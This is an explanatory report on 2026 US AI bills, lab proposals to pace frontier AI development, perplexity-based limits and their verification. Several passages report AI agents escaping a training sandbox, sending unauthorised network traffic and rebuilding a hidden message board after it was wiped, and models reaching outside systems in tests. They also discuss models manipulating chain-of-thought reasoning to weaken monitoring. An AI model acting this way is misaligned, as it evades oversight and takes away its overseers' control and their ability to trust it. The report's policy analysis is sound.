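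SAFE would regulate companies' internal activity the most, because evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. A licence required only for public release would not have affected OpenAI's July tests. SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A much narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track to what extent AI systems build their successors, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides.

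Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start work until July 2028. Anthropic's Jack Clark thought in May 2026 that AI would more likely than not train its own successor before 2029, so the main rules might take effect only shortly before that happens, or after it.

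None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, a large change from earlier in the year. The Great American AI Act, a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have displaced many state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought that displacing state rules made it harmful on balance. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. SAFE is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, but its one Republican backer, Maloy, is far from enough to show that it could pass.

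### Objections to regulation

Officials may not know enough to judge a frontier model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff calls himself "far from an expert" but says that lawmakers have a duty to learn, and that Congress already made the mistake of leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. Someone in government must be able to evaluate models, even if legislators don't do it themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a federal approval requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It also noted that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Congress could address much of this problem with funding, though the government would still have to compete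 with the labs' salaries.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", in remarks published by Capitol Releases. He proposes a competitive market of independent verifiers who can update their methods without waiting for Congress. But competition could also reward the verifiers who are easiest to satisfy, the danger Brundage recognized in auditing, so the government would still have to supervise them. California's slower remedy is to ask its Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year.

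Approval could also delay useful products. OpenAI published its formal Critical rating for Astra two days before it began selling the model, which is far too little time for a regulator to examine the evidence from scratch. This supports SAFE's plan to place evaluators inside companies, where they could follow a model through training instead of starting when it is ready for sale.

Some opponents worry about the cost to smaller firms. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July version of FRONTIER, replied that the bill applied to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spared startups (statement carried by Capitol Releases). That bill set its higher tiers by how much a company spends on AI development, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Spending is a better basis than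 revenue because it would cover a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell.

One objection to such laws is that if American labs have to wait for approval, Chinese developers could overtake them and release equally dangerous models with weaker protections. How strong this objection is depends on the rule. Writing a quarterly summary of internal risks will not make a lab lose its lead, and a rule that makes labs protect their weights helps them keep it, since a stolen model gives a competitor the results without the expense of developing them. Chinese companies also face binding rules. The objection is much stronger against a limit on how fast models may improve, because such a limit could hold back American companies while their rivals continued. GovAI recommends both a limit of this kind and international agreements to pace progress, with tools for checking that other countries comply.

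## The 2026 proposals for labs to slow down together

In September 2026, about a week apart, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive each argued that precautions by any one company were no longer enough. Both called for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast labs develop more capable models. By December the two companies were publishing training figures that labs rarely share and debating what a common limit should measure, but they had not agreed on a limit.

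### The September essays

*An Alien Mind*, which Jakub Pachocki published on September 6, 2026, was the first of the proposals. He wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He was less confident that people would be able to monitor it. OpenAI oversees its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it.

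Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and newer ones can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

He gave one strong argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, which is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. He still thought "racing forward at all costs" was absurd. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until governments or other bodies required every developer to meet the same safety standards. Yet he said OpenAI was directing its research towards automated AI research because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He did not think greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice.

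Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed the next weekend. He had long argued that Anthropic could start a "race to the top" by building carefully and making safety something companies compete on. In the essay, he concluded that this was no longer enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so work on the risks could keep up. One reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, that the growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". He wanted a slowdown rather than a halt, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

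*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how rivals reacted. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. These endorsements didn't commit them to any action. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same. That promise is more useful than the endorsements, because nobody can confirm that a lab has slowed down without seeing inside it. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for AI legislation and a list of voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

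The White House did not take up the call to slow down. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

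### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, Pachocki made a more specific proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors. Developers would commit to not crossing a first limit until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

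Altman and Greg Brockman presented a broader version on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted labs to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. For example, if a medical model's reasoning baffled doctors one year but they could check it with AI tools the next, there would be a case for allowing a somewhat smarter model.

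Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because it would take something like a global surveillance regime. A limit that every developer must respect raises a similar enforcement problem. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

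In his December 2026 commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." His criticism fits the first draft, which no lab could yet violate, but it is too harsh on the principle. A duty to prove safety before going further would be a real limit if somebody enforced it. Pachocki was blunter in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* published on December 7. "We must establish a stopping point," he said, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

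### How perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain it remains. If a test passage has two tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16. The square root, taken because there are two tokens, is 1/4, and its reciprocal is a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

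Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, the two models have losses of 1.39 and 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. When the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Small differences in loss add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.70 assigns the correct text a probability about 10²⁶ times higher than a model with a loss of 0.76.

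METR's analysis of the scores suggests there is little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The change of pace may be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this, but reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged having little test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have shifted the scores.

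### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw serious problems with using it as a limit.

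The main one is that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
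| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o1 and o3, the two models trained to reason at length. Mowshowitz similarly points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would therefore have done little to restrain the shift to reasoning models.

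Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because labs would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

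Kaplan expected this shift and warned that it "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki wrote in his September essay that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its reasoning to reach the goal, even if its thoughts seemed well aligned beforehand. This supports Kaplan's warning, because a cap could push labs towards the kind of training that makes models harder to trust.

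A lab could also improve or worsen its score without changing what its finished model can do. Kaplan pointed out that the score depends on how a lab arranges training and formats the test. It also depends on the tokenizer, and Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 90 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would already be inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but each lab also tests on its own private code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how fast the scores fall.

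He would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch more of the danger but give companies more to argue about. METR spent eleven weeks estimating the speedup at Anthropic and still could not establish whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Perplexity may therefore be useful as one limit among several, particularly since a lab can measure it before training the model to act on its own.

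### Why neither company slows down alone

Even with a perfect measure, a lab would want to know what its rivals were going to do. Two companies, A and B, might each fear both losing control of AI and losing the market to the other. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two companies, with A's number first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
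| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each.

A penalty for racing can change the result. With a 2-point penalty, a company that races gets 2 points if the other slows down and -1 if the other races too, so slowing down is better in both cases. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors caught only 40% of violations, the expected penalty would be 0.8 points, less than the 1 point a company gains by racing.

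The result also changes if each company believes that racing ahead alone could end in a disaster that would hurt it too, which lowers the payoff for doing so from 4 to 2. Each company then does best by doing whatever the other does, so it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. In this version the companies need reliable information about each other, but they don't need penalties.

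Repeated dealings also help. In the original game, a company that breaks an agreement gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round, because its rival stops cooperating. That may be enough to deter it from breaking the agreement, unless a single round of racing creates a lead that the rival can never close. Recursive self-improvement might create such a lead, and the threat of later retaliation would then not work.

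The labs' public statements fit the version in which information is enough. However, a company that intended to race would also have reason to call for a joint slowdown, hoping its rival would slow down first. The labs' spending suggests that information is not enough, because a company with large computing commitments loses more by waiting. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made up to $517 billion of computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026.

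There are also more than two labs. If one company needs five others to slow down, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 59%.

The game exaggerates how helpless a single company is. OpenAI held back work on Astra on its own in August, and Constantin reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A lab can evidently tolerate a short delay, but these pauses are weak evidence that it would accept one lasting a year.

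### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a concern for safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a court could reject a safety defence for the same reason.

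Labs have options that carry less antitrust risk. Each company can set its own limit, and Kaplan says labs could adopt Pachocki's idea "individually". But if they settled the details privately beforehand, a court might infer an agreement. Labs can also help develop safety standards, which courts usually judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. And they can lobby together for a law, because antitrust law protects joint appeals to government. If Congress let officials limit how fast models improve, as the proposed SAFE AI Act would, companies that obeyed would not be colluding.

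The legal obstacle exists for a good reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown agreed among the leading labs could protect their positions as well as the public, and they would have an incentive to design the limit to be hardest on labs that were catching up. A public authority could also write a bad rule, but it would not profit from one in the same way.

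### What inspectors could verify

An outside evaluator could run every lab's pretrained models on the same secret set of test passages. This would solve the problem of private test data, and scoring by character would make results comparable across different tokenizers. The evaluator would also need to know that each lab had presented all its models, which is why Amodei's promise of employee-level access matters.

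Reinforcement learning is harder to police. A model in training attempts tasks much as it does when customers use it, so an inspector who could see only the chips' activity might struggle to tell training from customer use. Access to complete training records would let the inspector distinguish them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than improvements to an algorithm, but the two governments trusted each other far less than American AI companies need to. The treaty also gave inspectors the right to enter the sites, whereas METR entered Anthropic with the company's permission.

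### Doubts about the labs

On September 8, two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, said he was leaving Anthropic. Curi and colleagues quote his judgement that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon did not accept that the race excused the people taking part in it, and he left to avoid contributing to it.

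Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure is a personal judgement, because nobody has the data to calculate such a risk. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". But unlike Coxon, he believed that the company was trying its best, and he stayed.

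Palisade Research, an advocacy group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, interviewed twelve current and former employees of the three leading labs. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) notes that Palisade was still looking for a sceptic to interview, so the interviews are not a guide to what typical staff believe.

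The pacing proposals offer a way to test Alex Bores's complaint that technology companies' lobbying contradicts their public messages. A lab that wants the same limits for itself and its rivals should lobby for a law that would impose them. If its lobbyists oppose such a law, or try to remove its enforcement powers, the essays will deserve less weight.

### The claim that China would not pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown on September 8. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

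Bessent is sure that China will race, and if he is right, racing is the better response for the United States. But his own government did little to test that prediction. By early October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Refusing to negotiate makes it harder to learn whether China would accept a verified limit.

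The prediction is also a stronger objection to a long pause than to Amodei's proposal. He accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and he considers the most ambitious global agreements unlikely. If American labs were nine months ahead, for example, they could spend three of those months on safety and still be six months ahead. How much time they could spare depends on the size of the lead and on how well they protect their models from theft. Pachocki was more ambitious and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

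### What one lab could publish alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues look for a first step that does not depend on rivals, Congress or China. They want every lab to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can stop a project, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

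An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the company has either used or tested in front of independent observers. If the company has done neither, it should say so. For example, a lab might publish that a named executive has been able to halt any training run since March, that staff challenged 40 decisions in the last quarter and nine changed as a result, and that outsiders watched a practice shutdown in May.

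OpenAI did not meet this standard with Astra, because it did not name the person who approved the release.

The paper also asks labs to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building takes 60 days and checking takes 40, the checkers can keep up. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, two new systems will be ready by the time the checkers finish the first. The events of 2026 suggest that checking can be slow. According to a United Nations scientific panel, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

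A lab could publish all this without revealing how capable its models are or slowing down, so it would lose little by going first. For the same reason, publication alone would not reduce the incentive to race. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as a first step, to be followed by contracts that give outsiders the power to stop a project, and then by laws. They support this approach with fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota production line, and find that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party. These examples show that one party's rule can grow into something larger, but not how often this happens, because rules that led nowhere are much less likely to be remembered.

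### Rehearsing the politics of a catastrophe

While they argued over limits, executives were also preparing in case restraint failed. On October 9, Axios reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for "a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event". According to the report, which Herbst quotes, they thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

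The news site Decrypt reported that, by Herbst's account, the companies' planning involved working through worst-case scenarios and hurrying to educate members of Congress. The executives believed that no regulation could pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the rules politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios, none of which it treated as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

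Herbst concludes that the executives expected a catastrophe. OpenAI disputes this in its reply, and hospitals and power companies also plan for disasters without believing they will happen. A lab would be irresponsible not to prepare for an attack involving its models. Preparing for the political reaction is different, because it protects the company as well as the public. Laws written in a crisis can be bad, and legislators may well need expert help, but a lab whose model had caused the damage would have the strongest interest in how legislators judged the lab.

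The exercises would be more useful if the companies published what they had learned. A rehearsal might reveal, for example, that nobody could shut down a model over a weekend, or that a lab did not know which official to call. Anthropic announced one practical restriction on the day of the Axios report, without waiting for its competitors. After finding more cases of its models reaching outside systems during tests, it barred all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.
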